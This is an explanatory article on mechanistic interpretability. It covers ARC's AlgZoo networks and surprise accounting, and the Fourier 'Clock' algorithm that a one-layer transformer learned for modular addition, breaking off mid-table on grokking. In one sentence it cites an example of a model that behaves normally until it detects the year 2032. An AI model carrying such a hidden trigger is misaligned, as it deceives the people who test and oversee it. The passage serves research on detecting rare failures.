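# Small neural networks that have been completely reverse-engineered

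## What it means to reverse-engineer a neural network completely

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called parameters or weights. A training program starts them at random values, then repeatedly measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a set of examples and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many thousands of steps, the network may classify photographs or continue sentences very well, but nobody has written the procedure it uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), also makes the point that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

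Reverse-engineering a network means working back from its finished weights, and from the values it computes on particular inputs, to the unwritten procedure it follows. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to turning a compiled program back into source code that a person can read. The field that attempts it is called mechanistic interpretability. Researchers have every number in the networks they study, but *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) points out that one could write out a whole network as a giant composite function and still have no explanation of its behaviour. A "complete" account therefore has to be easier to follow than the weights and still true of them. Leaving nothing out isn't enough, because the list of weights already does that. Researchers have differed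 a good deal over how accurate the account must be.

Most of the well-known cases descend from *Circuits*, a series of articles that began in the online journal Distill in March 2020. Chris Olah had started trying to explain neurons from their weights in 2018. The opening article, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), proposed studying an image classifier, InceptionV1, neuron by neuron, and made three claims that it labelled speculative. The first is that features, meaning properties of the input that a neuron or a combination of neurons represents, are the basic units of a network. The second is that weights join features into circuits that carry out identifiable computations. The third, the universality hypothesis, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks. In December 2021 Elhage and colleagues, a group at Anthropic that included Olah, extended this work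 to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They began with toy versions of at most two layers, and wrote that they were still a very long way from fully reverse-engineering a large one. Barez and colleagues point to earlier work with the same ambition, from the 1990s, in which Giles, Omlin and others extracted finite-state automata, a simple kind of rule-following machine, from networks that process a sequence one item at a time.

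### Neurons, weights and transformers

A neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. In the best-known small cases, that function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The output is the neuron's activation. Weights stay fixed after training, while activations depend on the input. The last layer produces a score, or logit, for each possible answer, and the answer with the highest logit is the network's prediction.

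Two neurons are enough to pick the larger of two numbers, *a* and *b*. The first neuron has weights +1 and −1, so its activation is ReLU(*a* − *b*). The second has the reverse weights, so its activation is ReLU(*b* − *a*). Each neuron feeds its own logit with a weight of 1. For the inputs 5 and 3, the activations are 2 and 0, so the logit for "first" is higher and the network picks the first number. Training would hardly ever produce weights this round, but the example is useful for seeing what the field's tools can do.

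An image network typically applies the same neuron at every position in the picture, using a small grid of weights, say 5 by 5. This repeated operation is called a convolution.

Many neurons represent more than one feature. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several of them. A feature is then a direction in activation space, meaning a particular weighted combination of neurons.

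A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or symbols. The embedding turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and the unembedding turns a vector back into a logit for every token that could come next. Elhage and colleagues start with a transformer that has nothing between the embedding and the unembedding. It can use only the current token, so at best it can reproduce statistics about pairs of tokens, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

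Pair statistics aren't enough to complete "The capital of France is", because the current token at the last position is "is" and the relevant information comes earlier. An attention head can bring that information forward. For each position, the head scores that position and all earlier ones, converts the scores into proportions that add up to 1, and uses them to mix information from those positions. Elhage and colleagues stress that the choice of positions is separable from what the head copies from them, so researchers can study the two with different products of weight matrices. An MLP layer, by contrast, processes each position separately through a layer of neurons. According to Barez and colleagues, attention heads mainly route and combine information across positions, and MLP layers often transform features or retrieve facts. In the example, heads might carry "France" and "capital"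 to the last position, and an MLP layer might supply "Paris".

The heads and MLP layers all communicate through the residual stream, a running vector at each position to which every layer adds its output:

final vector = embedding + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP layers

Because this is a sum, researchers can split a logit into the contributions of separate components (this simplified picture omits the rescaling step found in most transformers). The residual stream has no preferred axes. Rotating it, along with all the matrices that read from it and write to it, would leave the network's behaviour unchanged. Its individual coordinates therefore need not mean anything, so researchers look for meaningful directions instead. Inside an MLP layer, ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so single neurons may be meaningful.

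### Four tools and their limits

Reading the weights is the most direct method. In the two-neuron network above, the weights are the explanation, which holds for every pair of numbers, including untested ones. Trained networks are harder to read. When Olah and colleagues looked at the weights that feed a curve-detecting neuron from a simpler curve detector, they found positive weights laid out along the shape of the curve. Even in this very clear case, they also found many smaller weights whose role they didn't understand. The method also requires some prior idea of what the neurons at both ends of a connection represent. If each neuron has five unrelated meanings, a single weight combines 25 connections between meanings, and nobody can consider them separately.

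Ablation means removing or replacing a component and measuring how performance changes. If the first neuron of the two-neuron network is set to zero, the network still answers correctly whenever *b* is larger, but its outputs tie at 0 whenever *a* is larger. This is good evidence that the neuron matters for one half of the task, but weaker evidence about what it computes. The evidence is weaker still in networks where each neuron takes part in several features, because, as Millière and Buckner note, removing a unit then disturbs far more than the function a researcher had in mind. A more demanding form of ablation replaces a component with the formula proposed to explain it. Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, did this with a network that adds numbers. Performance didn't fall, and in some cases it rose, which would be odd if the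 formula had missed something important.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property out of a network's activations. A probe's success shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. In the two-neuron network, for example, the two activations add up to the size of the gap between *a* and *b*, so a probe could read that size perfectly, but it makes no difference to which number the network picks. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough equipment could decode the word from the ripples, but that doesn't mean the pond represents the word.

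*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews several experiments that support these worries. Hewitt and Liang gave probes randomised labels, which a probe can get right only by memorising, and found that the more flexible, non-linear probes often did well. A high score may therefore partly reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the network represents. Ravichander and colleagues trained networks on data where a property took the same value in every example, making it useless for the task, and found that probes could still learn to predict the property from the activations. Elazar and colleagues found that they could remove an easily probed property from a language model's activations without a large drop in performance. Even with better controls, a researcher has to think of a property before probing for it.

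Intervention addresses the question of use. Here researchers edit an activation while the network runs, and check whether the output changes in the way their explanation predicts. Feed 5 and 3 to the two-neuron network, overwrite the activations 2 and 0 with 0 and 2, and it picks the second number. The common version for transformers is activation patching, which Millière and Buckner illustrate with capitals:

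1. Run the model on "The capital of France is" and store its activations.
2. Run it on "The capital of Germany is", where the answer should be "Berlin".
3. Run the Germany prompt again, but replace the activation of one component with the stored value from the France run.

If the answer moves towards "Paris", that component carries information that affects the answer. Repeating the third step for many components gives a rough map of where the relevant computation happens.

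Even so, a successful intervention only shows what happens on the inputs the researcher tried, and it doesn't rule out other routes to the same output. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal in language models. Researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that steers a model towards or away from refusing a request, but the model may also encode refusal elsewhere or in another form.

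### Four standards of understanding

Authors who claim to understand a network have meant at least four different things by it.

The least demanding claim is that researchers have located a feature. Barez and colleagues require a feature to be causally relevant as well as predictive, so a probe alone is not enough to establish one. The best-known result on a transformer trained on the board game Othello meets this standard. Researchers found a representation of the board inside the network and showed that intervening on it changes the predicted moves, but they did not recover the full procedure by which the network chooses a move.

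A stronger claim describes a circuit, the set of components and connections that produces one behaviour. Olah and colleagues argue that circuits make interpretability falsifiable, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens after an edit to its weights. They concede that a statement about a circuit covers much less than a statement about the whole model. The curve detectors of InceptionV1, a large image classifier, meet this standard but are only a small part of the network. Induction heads, attention heads that continue a repeated pattern in a text, also meet it, but they belong to language models whose other workings remain mostly unexplained. An account of a circuit can identify a real causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour, and it's hard to tell from the account itself that this has happened.

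Some researchers go further and describe a whole network's procedure, from input to output, then test the description by ablation. The standard example is modular addition, which is addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on it and supported their account with regularities in the weights and activations, a close analysis of individual neurons, and the replacement test described above. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) calls the procedure they found "a completely understandable algorithm". This kind of account is probably what most people mean by fully reverse-engineering a network.

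An explanation that survives ablation can still be challenged. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes how later researchers changed the training settings and got networks that do modular addition by qualitatively different mechanisms. Their results limit how far the original account generalises, but don't refute it for the original network. An extension of the account to networks that multiply permutations faced a more serious challenge when Stander and colleagues trained networks under identical conditions and concluded that they follow a different procedure.

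The most demanding standard requires a description good enough to deduce the network's accuracy without running it on samples. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) set out this standard in January 2026 in *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small trained networks, and calls the deduced figure a mechanistic estimate. For the two-neuron network, the deduction takes one line: ReLU(*a* − *b*) is above zero exactly when *a* is larger, and likewise for *b*, so the accuracy is 100% whenever the numbers differ. Mechanistic estimates can also be very crude. If a network chooses among ten options, a guess of 10% made before any analysis counts as one. ARC therefore judges an estimate by how close it comes for a given amount of computation, compared with random sampling. It reserves the phrase "full understanding" for a stricter test, surprise accounting, which also penalises an explanation for every unexplained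 coincidence it relies on. Compact proofs, a related idea from other researchers, use an explanation to prove a minimum accuracy with less work than checking every input.

This standard can expose errors that ablation can miss. An account in which a neuron "approximately" computes some quantity may pass every test on typical inputs, even though nobody has worked out how often the approximation fails. A deduction of the accuracy has to deal with those failures. But the standard doesn't require a readable algorithm or an explanation that a person would find illuminating. ARC's analysis of its smallest example is more or less a brute-force check of the possible cases, and ARC says that its wider approach is ambitious and mechanistic but perhaps not "interpretability". The standard has been very hard to meet in practice. The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands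 has 32 parameters. The next largest on which it has spent substantial effort has 432, and ARC does not yet understand it to the same degree.

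## Networks of 10, 32 and 432 parameters that find the second-largest number

The AlgZoo collection covers four families of simple tasks, with networks of 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC has spent by far the most time on the family of recurrent networks that read a sequence of numbers and report the position of the second-largest. For the sequence 4, 6, 1, the correct answer is the first position, because only 6 is larger than 4.

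A recurrent network reads its input one item at a time and carries a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. Here the hidden state has one entry per neuron, and the whole network fits in three lines:

*h*₀ = 0

*h*ₜ = ReLU(*A* *h*ₜ₋₁ + *b* *x*ₜ), for *t* = 1, …, *n*

logits = *C* *h*ₙ

The *t*-th number in the sequence is *x*ₜ. The input weights *b* feed it to the neurons, the hidden weights *A* mix the old state into the new one, and the output weights *C* turn the final state into one logit per position. A network with *d* neurons and *n* numbers has *d* + *d*² + *nd* parameters. Two neurons and two numbers give 10, four neurons and three numbers give 32, and sixteen neurons and ten numbers give 432. ARC measured accuracy on numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution, a bell curve centred on zero, so about half are negative.

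### Ten parameters, by hand

When there are only two numbers, the second-largest is just the smaller one. ARC built a network by hand that always finds it:

- input weights *b*: (+1, −1)
- hidden weights *A*: rows (−1, +1) and (+1, −1)
- output weights *C*: rows (+1, −1) and (−1, +1)

Suppose the inputs are 3 and then 1.

1. The state starts at (0, 0), so the two neurons receive only 3 and −3 from the input. ReLU leaves (3, 0).
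2. The hidden weights turn (3, 0) into (−3, 3). The second input adds (1, −1), which makes (−2, 2), and ReLU leaves (0, 2).
3. The output weights turn (0, 2) into the logits −2 and 2. The second position wins, correctly.

When the larger number comes last, as in the sequence 1, 3, the state becomes (1, 0) and then (2, 0). The logits are 2 and −2, so the network outputs the first position.

This method never fails. After the first step, one neuron holds *x*₁ if *x*₁ is positive, and the other holds |*x*₁| if *x*₁ is negative. In both cases, the hidden weights turn the state into (−*x*₁, *x*₁). The final activations are therefore ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁) and ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂), the same as in the two-neuron network that picks the larger of two numbers. The output weights are reversed, so this network picks the smaller number.

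### Deducing the trained network's error rate

Training produced a network of the same size that gets about 1 pair in 13,000 wrong. ARC's analysis first rescales the network's neurons. Multiplying all the weights into a neuron by a positive constant, and dividing all the weights out of it by the same constant, doesn't change the outputs. After rescaling, the input weights are exactly +1 and −1, and all the other weights have the same signs as in the hand-built version but different sizes. The two negative hidden weights lie between −1 and 0, and the two positive ones are at least 1.

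A ReLU neuron is either on or off, and as long as the pattern of on and off stays the same, the network is a linear formula. Let Δ be the logit for the second position minus the logit for the first. It should be positive when *x*₁ is larger and negative when *x*₂ is larger. ARC proved from the weights that within each piece

Δ = *a*₁*x*₁ − *a*₂*x*₂

where both coefficients are positive but vary from piece to piece. The network has no constant terms, so on a plot of *x*₁ against *x*₂ the pieces are wedges that meet at the origin. There are six of them.

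In four wedges, the relative size of the coefficients guarantees the right answer. In one, for instance, *x*₂ is larger than *x*₁, both are positive, and *a*₂ is larger than *a*₁, so Δ has to be negative. All the errors come from the two wedges that contain the line *x*₁ = *x*₂. For perfect answers there, the coefficients would have to be equal, and in the trained network they agree only to about 1 part in 2¹¹, or 2,048. The boundary between the network's two answers is therefore slightly tilted, by about 1/4,096 of a radian on each side of the origin. The inputs are equally likely to fall in any direction from the origin, so the error rate is the share of the full circle that these two slivers take up:

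(2 × 1/4,096) ÷ 2π ≈ 1/13,000

The measured error rate is very close to this. Sampling (running the network on random inputs and counting the mistakes) would have needed tens of thousands of runs to reach the same precision.

This deduced figure is a mechanistic estimate. ARC has no exact definition of "mechanistic", as one of its researchers acknowledges in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal overview of the programme. The working rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. This applies to parts of a network as well as the whole, so if two neurons are correlated on 100 samples, one cannot assume that they are correlated in general.

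A mechanistic estimate, unlike a proof, may rest on the assumption that there is no structure until someone points some out, and then the estimate has to change. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* gives the digits of π as an example. Nobody has proved that a tenth of them are zeros, but 1/10 is the sensible estimate for anyone who knows of no pattern in them.

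### Counting surprise

An estimate can be accurate even though the explanation behind it is little more than a list of cases. Surprise accounting, ARC's stricter test, adds two quantities, both in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly calling a fair coin toss:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first term is the penalty for unexplained coincidences. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is once the explanation is known.

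ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs, which always outputs TRUE. With no explanation, the output for each of the 256 possible inputs is treated as a separate coin toss, so the total is 256 bits. Noticing that the last gate is an OR takes 1 bit, and because an OR gate outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs, the total falls to about 107 bits. One half of the circuit is also the exact negation of the other half. Checking this takes 22 more bits and brings the total down to 23, because "something or its opposite" is always true and nothing is left to explain.

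For the trained ten-parameter network, the tally is as follows.

| Step in the explanation | Bits |
|---|---|
| Rescale the neurons | 0 |
| Check the signs of all 10 weights | 10 |
| Check whether each of the 4 hidden weights is above or below 1 in size | 4 |
| Check which coefficient is larger in 4 wedges | 4 |
| Check that the coefficients agree to 1 part in 2¹¹ in 2 wedges | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

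The surprise given the explanation is close to zero, since the calculation was nearly exact. ARC counts a network as fully understood when the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting it, which is roughly how much work training did to make it different from a random network. ARC judges informally that 40 bits "plausibly matches" that number, but it did not count the optimisation separately. More than half of the total goes to stating that two pairs of coefficients are nearly equal, with no account of how they became so. ARC argues that training probably had to make them nearly equal, which seems reasonable for such a small network.

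The same approach wouldn't work for a much deeper network. The number of linear pieces grows exponentially with depth, so checking each piece would soon add up to more bits of surprise than it takes to write down the weights. It would also take far more computation than sampling.

### Thirty-two parameters

The 32-parameter network takes three numbers and picks out the second-largest 98.5% of the time. It is already deep enough that ARC wouldn't accept a pure case-by-case check as an explanation. Researchers used approximate symmetries in the weights so that one calculation could cover several similar cases. Their two estimates of the network's accuracy use different symmetries and need different amounts of computation.

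ARC tested the method by adding noise to the weights many times and averaging the squared error of the method's estimates across the altered networks, because an estimate for a single network could be right by luck. The method performed about as well as sampling. The result on surprise accounting is less clear, so ARC says only that it "more-or-less" fully understands the network. The analysis also led to a hand-built version with 99.99% accuracy.

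ARC makes this claim for no larger network, although the modular addition transformer, which met the looser test of ablation, is far bigger.

### 432 parameters

The 432-parameter network reads ten numbers and correctly identifies the second-largest 95.3% of the time. ARC couldn't check the network piece by piece, so it looked for features in the hidden state and found that a few neurons have very simple weights.

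Neurons 2 and 4 have almost no input from the other fourteen. With their weights rounded to whole numbers, they follow two rules:

new neuron 2 = ReLU(old neuron 2 + old neuron 4)

new neuron 4 = ReLU(*x* − old neuron 2 − old neuron 4)

Neurons 2 and 4 sum to the largest number so far, or zero if every number has been negative. Neuron 2 holds this running maximum from one step earlier, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number raised it.

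Three more neurons build on these two. Neuron 7 computes the running maximum minus the latest number. Neuron 6 does the same but leaves the second-to-last number out of the maximum, and neuron 1 leaves out the third-to-last. With the rounded weights, the sequence 4, 6, 1, 2 produces these activations:

| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
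| 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

After the third number, neuron 7 is at 5, which is 6 − 1. Neuron 6 is at 3, which is 4 − 1, because leaving out the 6 reduces the maximum to 4. These leave-one-out maxima are useful because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. ARC extended the idea by hand-building a 22-neuron network that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and is right 99% of the time.

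ARC still considers its account of the trained network incomplete. It has made sense of the sparse weights of five neurons, but most of the other eleven have dense connections, with no small group that researchers can study on its own. The hand-built network uses one good method, but ARC couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in it, so the trained network may work differently. The formulas for the five neurons are approximations. Nobody has worked out how large the errors are, but they grow as the neurons become more complex.

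Martin Keane, in the comments on ARC's post, explained more of how the network works as a whole. Removing almost any neuron greatly reduced accuracy, so the dense neurons do contribute. When he set every input except the two largest to zero, accuracy rose to 100%. In these simplified runs, the hidden state follows a spiral, and the output weights convert the angle along the spiral into a position. An offset about a quarter as large separates the cases where the largest number comes before the second-largest from those where it comes after.

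Keane then worked out which neurons are on at each step, which reduces the rest of the run to a single matrix. But the matrix is different for each of the 90 ordered pairs of positions that the two largest of the ten numbers can occupy. He wasn't sure that he had followed ARC's brief, and he didn't post a deduced accuracy. His simplified runs also leave out the other eight numbers, which would have to be included to estimate the network's 95.3% accuracy because their interference seems to cause its errors.

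ARC's formal challenge is to estimate this network's accuracy as precisely as sampling does with the same amount of computation, on average over noisy versions of the weights. ARC says it would consider a solution a major research breakthrough, but nobody appears to have published one.

The nearest success is with untrained networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method that carries an approximate probability distribution through the layers, using only the weights. On random networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. But the method depends on the weights being random, and training can create the sort of structure it ignores. Even for average outputs, deduction alone isn't always the best approach. jamesrahenry, a participant in a 2026 estimation contest, reported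 that purely analytic entries weren't competitive in its first phase.

### Whether the standard is fair

Sampling is much harder to beat as a way of estimating accuracy when the network fails often. One run of the 432-parameter network takes about 2,900 multiplications. A laptop can do a thousand runs in well under a second, which typically gives the accuracy to within 0.7 percentage points. A researcher could know what every neuron does and still fail to deduce the accuracy that precisely with so little computation. A thousand runs of the trained ten-parameter network would usually show no errors, so deduction easily gives a better estimate there.

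ARC cares most about rare failures. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, ARC's head of research, Hilton (2025), discussed catastrophic failures that are too rare for sampling to find but may become much more common when the inputs change. His example was a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Sampling today would never reveal this, but a deduction from the weights might. ARC's *Competing with sampling* adds that the goal is more concrete than the organisation's earlier ones. It also makes it hard for researchers to fool themselves, which matters because a plausible story about a few neurons can pass for an explanation of the whole network.

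But many useful explanations would fail this test, including ARC's own account of the running maximum. That account predicts what particular neurons will do, and it led to a network that is more accurate than the trained one. A reader can also learn from it whether the network keeps track of the largest number so far. Bau Lab, a university research group, sets puzzles about similarly simple transformers and reasonably asks only for the algorithm, in a clean, easy-to-follow notebook.

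ARC also argues that large language models can easily do AlgZoo's tasks, so fully understanding these small networks is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding large ones. This is persuasive if the goal is full understanding. DeepMind's interpretability team has given up that goal, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The argument is less persuasive as a forecast of how hard any given part of a large model will be to understand. A network with only sixteen neurons has to use nearly all of them at once, and a large model with more neurons available might do the same task in a way that is easier to understand.

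The 432-parameter network may still have a good explanation that researchers haven't found. In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's new executive director thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but gives less than a 50% chance that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon. AlgZoo bears mainly on the second claim, and the evidence so far is discouraging, because training found the 432-parameter network easily and several researchers have not managed to explain it. In an overview that covers the attempt to feed learned structure into estimates, the ARC researcher says that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and calls continued failure on good toy examples "a huge red flag".

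## How a one-layer transformer learned modular addition

The transformer in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* has about 227,000 parameters, more than 500 times as many as the AlgZoo network that nobody can yet explain. Researchers still understand the transformer far better, partly because Nanda and colleagues relied on ablation, which is a looser test, and partly because the transformer uses a procedure that can be described in four steps.

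The task is addition modulo 113. The numbers run from 0 to 112, and any larger sum wraps round, so 100 + 20 = 7. The network reads three tokens, *a*, *b* and an equals sign, and gives its answer at the equals sign. It has one layer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons, and its residual stream is 128 numbers wide. Each input number is a separate symbol, so nothing in the input indicates that 5 is one more than 4.

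There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them, roughly 3,800, and kept the rest for testing. They trained it for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training questions. They also used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight that doesn't help reduce the error fades towards zero.

### Adding by turning round a circle

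A clock hand needs no special rule for passing twelve, and the network does something similar with 113 numbers. It places the number *a* on a circle at the angle *wa*, where

*w* = 2π*k*/113

and the whole number *k* is the frequency. At frequency 1, the numbers go round the circle once, in order. At frequency 14, each step from one number to the next covers about 45 degrees, so 0 and 8 end up almost on top of each other. A cosine and a sine give the position of a point on the circle, and the procedure works with these.

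1. The embedding turns *a* and *b* into cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*), cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*), at a handful of frequencies.
2. The attention heads and the MLP layer multiply these together and combine the products into the position of the sum:

   cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

   sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

3. For each candidate answer *c*, the output weights turn the position back by *c*:

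   cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*))cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*))sin(*wc*)

4. The network adds up these values over its frequencies, which gives the logit for *c*.

(The paper misprints the first product in step 2 as cos(*wa*)cos(*wa*).) A cosine is largest when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the right answer gets the highest logit. Step 2 is hard for a network because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. Step 3 is much easier because each logit has a fixed *c*, so the weights can store cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) as constants. Nanda and colleagues call the procedure Fourier multiplication, and later papers often call it the Clock.

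Modulus 7 is small enough to work through by hand. Take 3 + 5, where the answer is 1. At frequency 1, each step is a seventh of a turn, which puts 3 at (−0.90, 0.43) and 5 at (−0.22, −0.97), with the cosine first. Step 2 then gives:

cosine of the sum = (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97) ≈ 0.62

sine of the sum = (0.43)(−0.22) + (−0.90)(−0.97) ≈ 0.78

The point (0.62, 0.78) is a seventh of the way round the circle, exactly where the number 1 sits. Steps 3 and 4 produce these scores:

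| Candidate answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 0 or 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 3 or 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 4 or 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

One frequency is enough to give the right answer the highest score, but the neighbouring answers score close to it. With all three frequencies, every wrong answer drops to the same low score.

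The extra frequencies matter more with modulus 113, where the points on the circle are closer together. At frequency 14, a wrong answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost the same as the right answer's 1. At frequency 35, that wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two scores removes the near-tie. The trained network uses five of the 56 possible frequencies. If all five had equal strength, the right answer would score 5 and answers off by 8 would score about 1.4.

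### Finding the procedure in the network

*A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022) presented the result informally before the full paper. The project grew out of Lieberum's observation that many activations inside the network rise and fall in regular waves as the inputs change. A Fourier transform measures how much of each frequency such a pattern contains. An embedding with no special structure would contain all 56 frequencies in roughly equal amounts, but the trained embedding contained only six in significant amounts. The later parts of the network made substantial use of five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Nanda and colleagues call these the key frequencies.

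The output weights give much better evidence of what the network does with the regular waves than the waves themselves, which are only suggestive. The matrix that maps the 512 neurons to the 113 logits could combine the neurons in up to 113 independent ways, but nearly all of it consists of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. The remainder is less than 0.55% of the matrix's size.

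If the account is right, the neurons should supply the position of the sum along those ten directions. The direction that feeds the cosine at frequency 14 carries approximately

44.6 cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − 43.6 sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

which is very close to 44.1 cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)). Training could have given the two products quite different coefficients, and then they would not have combined into a function of the sum. Across the ten directions, a single term of the predicted form explains between 93% and 98% of the variance. The logits fit well too. Five numbers, one strength for each key frequency, explain 95% of the variance in more than 1.4 million logits.

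Individual neurons are messier, though most of them follow the same pattern. For 433 of the 512, a formula made of waves at one frequency, and products of those waves, explains over 85% of the variance. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* gives such a formula for one neuron at frequency 42. If one regroups its terms, the part that depends on both numbers together is:

36 sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) − 24 cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) + 14 cos(*w*(*a* − *b*))

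The formula also contains a constant, waves in *a* alone and waves in *b* alone. The procedure doesn't use these terms or the term with *a* − *b*, and they almost entirely cancel out when the output weights combine the neurons.

Some of the multiplication happens earlier, in the attention heads. At the equals sign, each head divides nearly all its attention between *a* and *b*. The share that goes to *a* is about one half, plus a wave in *a*, minus the same wave in *b*. This formula explains 98% to 99% of the variance in each head. Because the share multiplies whatever the head copies, waves in one number multiply waves in the other. Two of the heads do this, at frequencies 35 and 52. The other two have attention patterns that are almost mirror images, so their variations cancel out and together they amplify the embeddings. Nanda and colleagues suspect that weight decay kept the embeddings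 small and that these heads compensate. The ReLU neurons do the rest of the multiplication, but exactly how was left unexplained, and later researchers took up the question.

The ablations test all of this by changing the network and measuring its loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Here the loss is the average of −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability the network gives the right answer.

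| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the waves in *a* + *b* in the neurons | 0.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten output directions | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove only the ten output directions | 5.27 |

Removing everything but the key frequencies from the logits reduces the loss by 70%. This improvement matters little, because the network answers practically every question correctly both before and after. Nanda and colleagues disregard a nearly fourfold rise in loss when they cut the path that carries the residual stream past the MLP layer, because the initial loss is so small. The same reasoning applies to the 70% fall.

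The last two rows are much stronger evidence. The network still works when only the ten directions that the account predicts remain in the space of 512 neurons. Removing those ten and keeping everything else raises the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that comes from giving all 113 answers the same probability. The information the network uses for addition must therefore pass through those ten directions.

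### The same waves in other networks

Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks from different random starting weights. Each learned its own set of three or four key frequencies, and the ablations gave similar results. They also got similar results with most of their variations on the original design, including a modulus of 53 or 109, a second layer, and different amounts of training data.

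The formula fit some networks less well than others. In a network trained on 80% of the questions, which had only two key frequencies, the predicted cosines explained 64% of the variance in the logits. The network still answered more than 99.95% of the test questions correctly. Nanda and colleagues count it as a variation on the same algorithm. This may well be right, but the formula doesn't account for the other 36% of the variance.

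All of these networks were transformers, so their shared structure could have come from the architecture. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks Trained on Modular Addition* (Rangamani, 2025) checked this with a recurrent network, the type in AlgZoo. The network had a hidden state of 256 numbers and used tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, instead of ReLU. Rangamani kept the modulus of 113 and again trained on 30% of the questions.

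This network learned to use six frequencies, which dominate the embedding, every hidden state and the output weights. Perfect accuracy requires exactly twelve directions in the output matrix, two for each frequency. Along those directions, waves in *a* + *b* fit the final hidden state with relative errors between 0.3% and 1.7%.

Rangamani also removed the frequencies from the output matrix. Taking out any single one left accuracy at 99.4% or higher. When they were removed cumulatively, accuracy was still 100% with two gone, but fell to 87.3% with three, 28.3% with four and 6.2% with five. With all six gone it was 0.885%, or one in 113, which is chance. In the transformer, removing any one key frequency clearly raised the loss. The two results are compatible, because the right answer can lose much of its lead and still score highest.

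Rangamani calls this a complete description of how the recurrent network solves the task. It is complete in that it covers every stage from input to output and removing the frequencies has the predicted effect, but it is less detailed than the account of the transformer. Rangamani shows that the hidden state contains waves in *a* + *b*, but not how the recurrent weights and tanh produce them. The matrix that carries the state from one step to the next needs 32 directions, well over twice as many as the output, and Rangamani couldn't match its individual directions to individual frequencies.

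### Grokking

The transformer's accuracy on the training questions soon reached 100%, but its accuracy on the test questions stayed low for thousands of epochs. Then, after about 10,000 epochs, test accuracy climbed quickly to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues at OpenAI had described this behaviour in 2022 and named it grokking.

Nanda and colleagues knew how the network implemented the rule, so they could check whether it had memorised its training questions and then, much later, found the rule by chance. They saved copies of the network throughout training and calculated two new measures on them.

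Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies and a constant are kept in the logits. It is low once the wave procedure works well by itself. Excluded loss is the loss on the training questions when only the key frequencies are removed. Memorised answers should be spread across all the frequencies, so removing the five key ones should raise the loss only slightly. A low excluded loss therefore means the network still relies on memorised answers.

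| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
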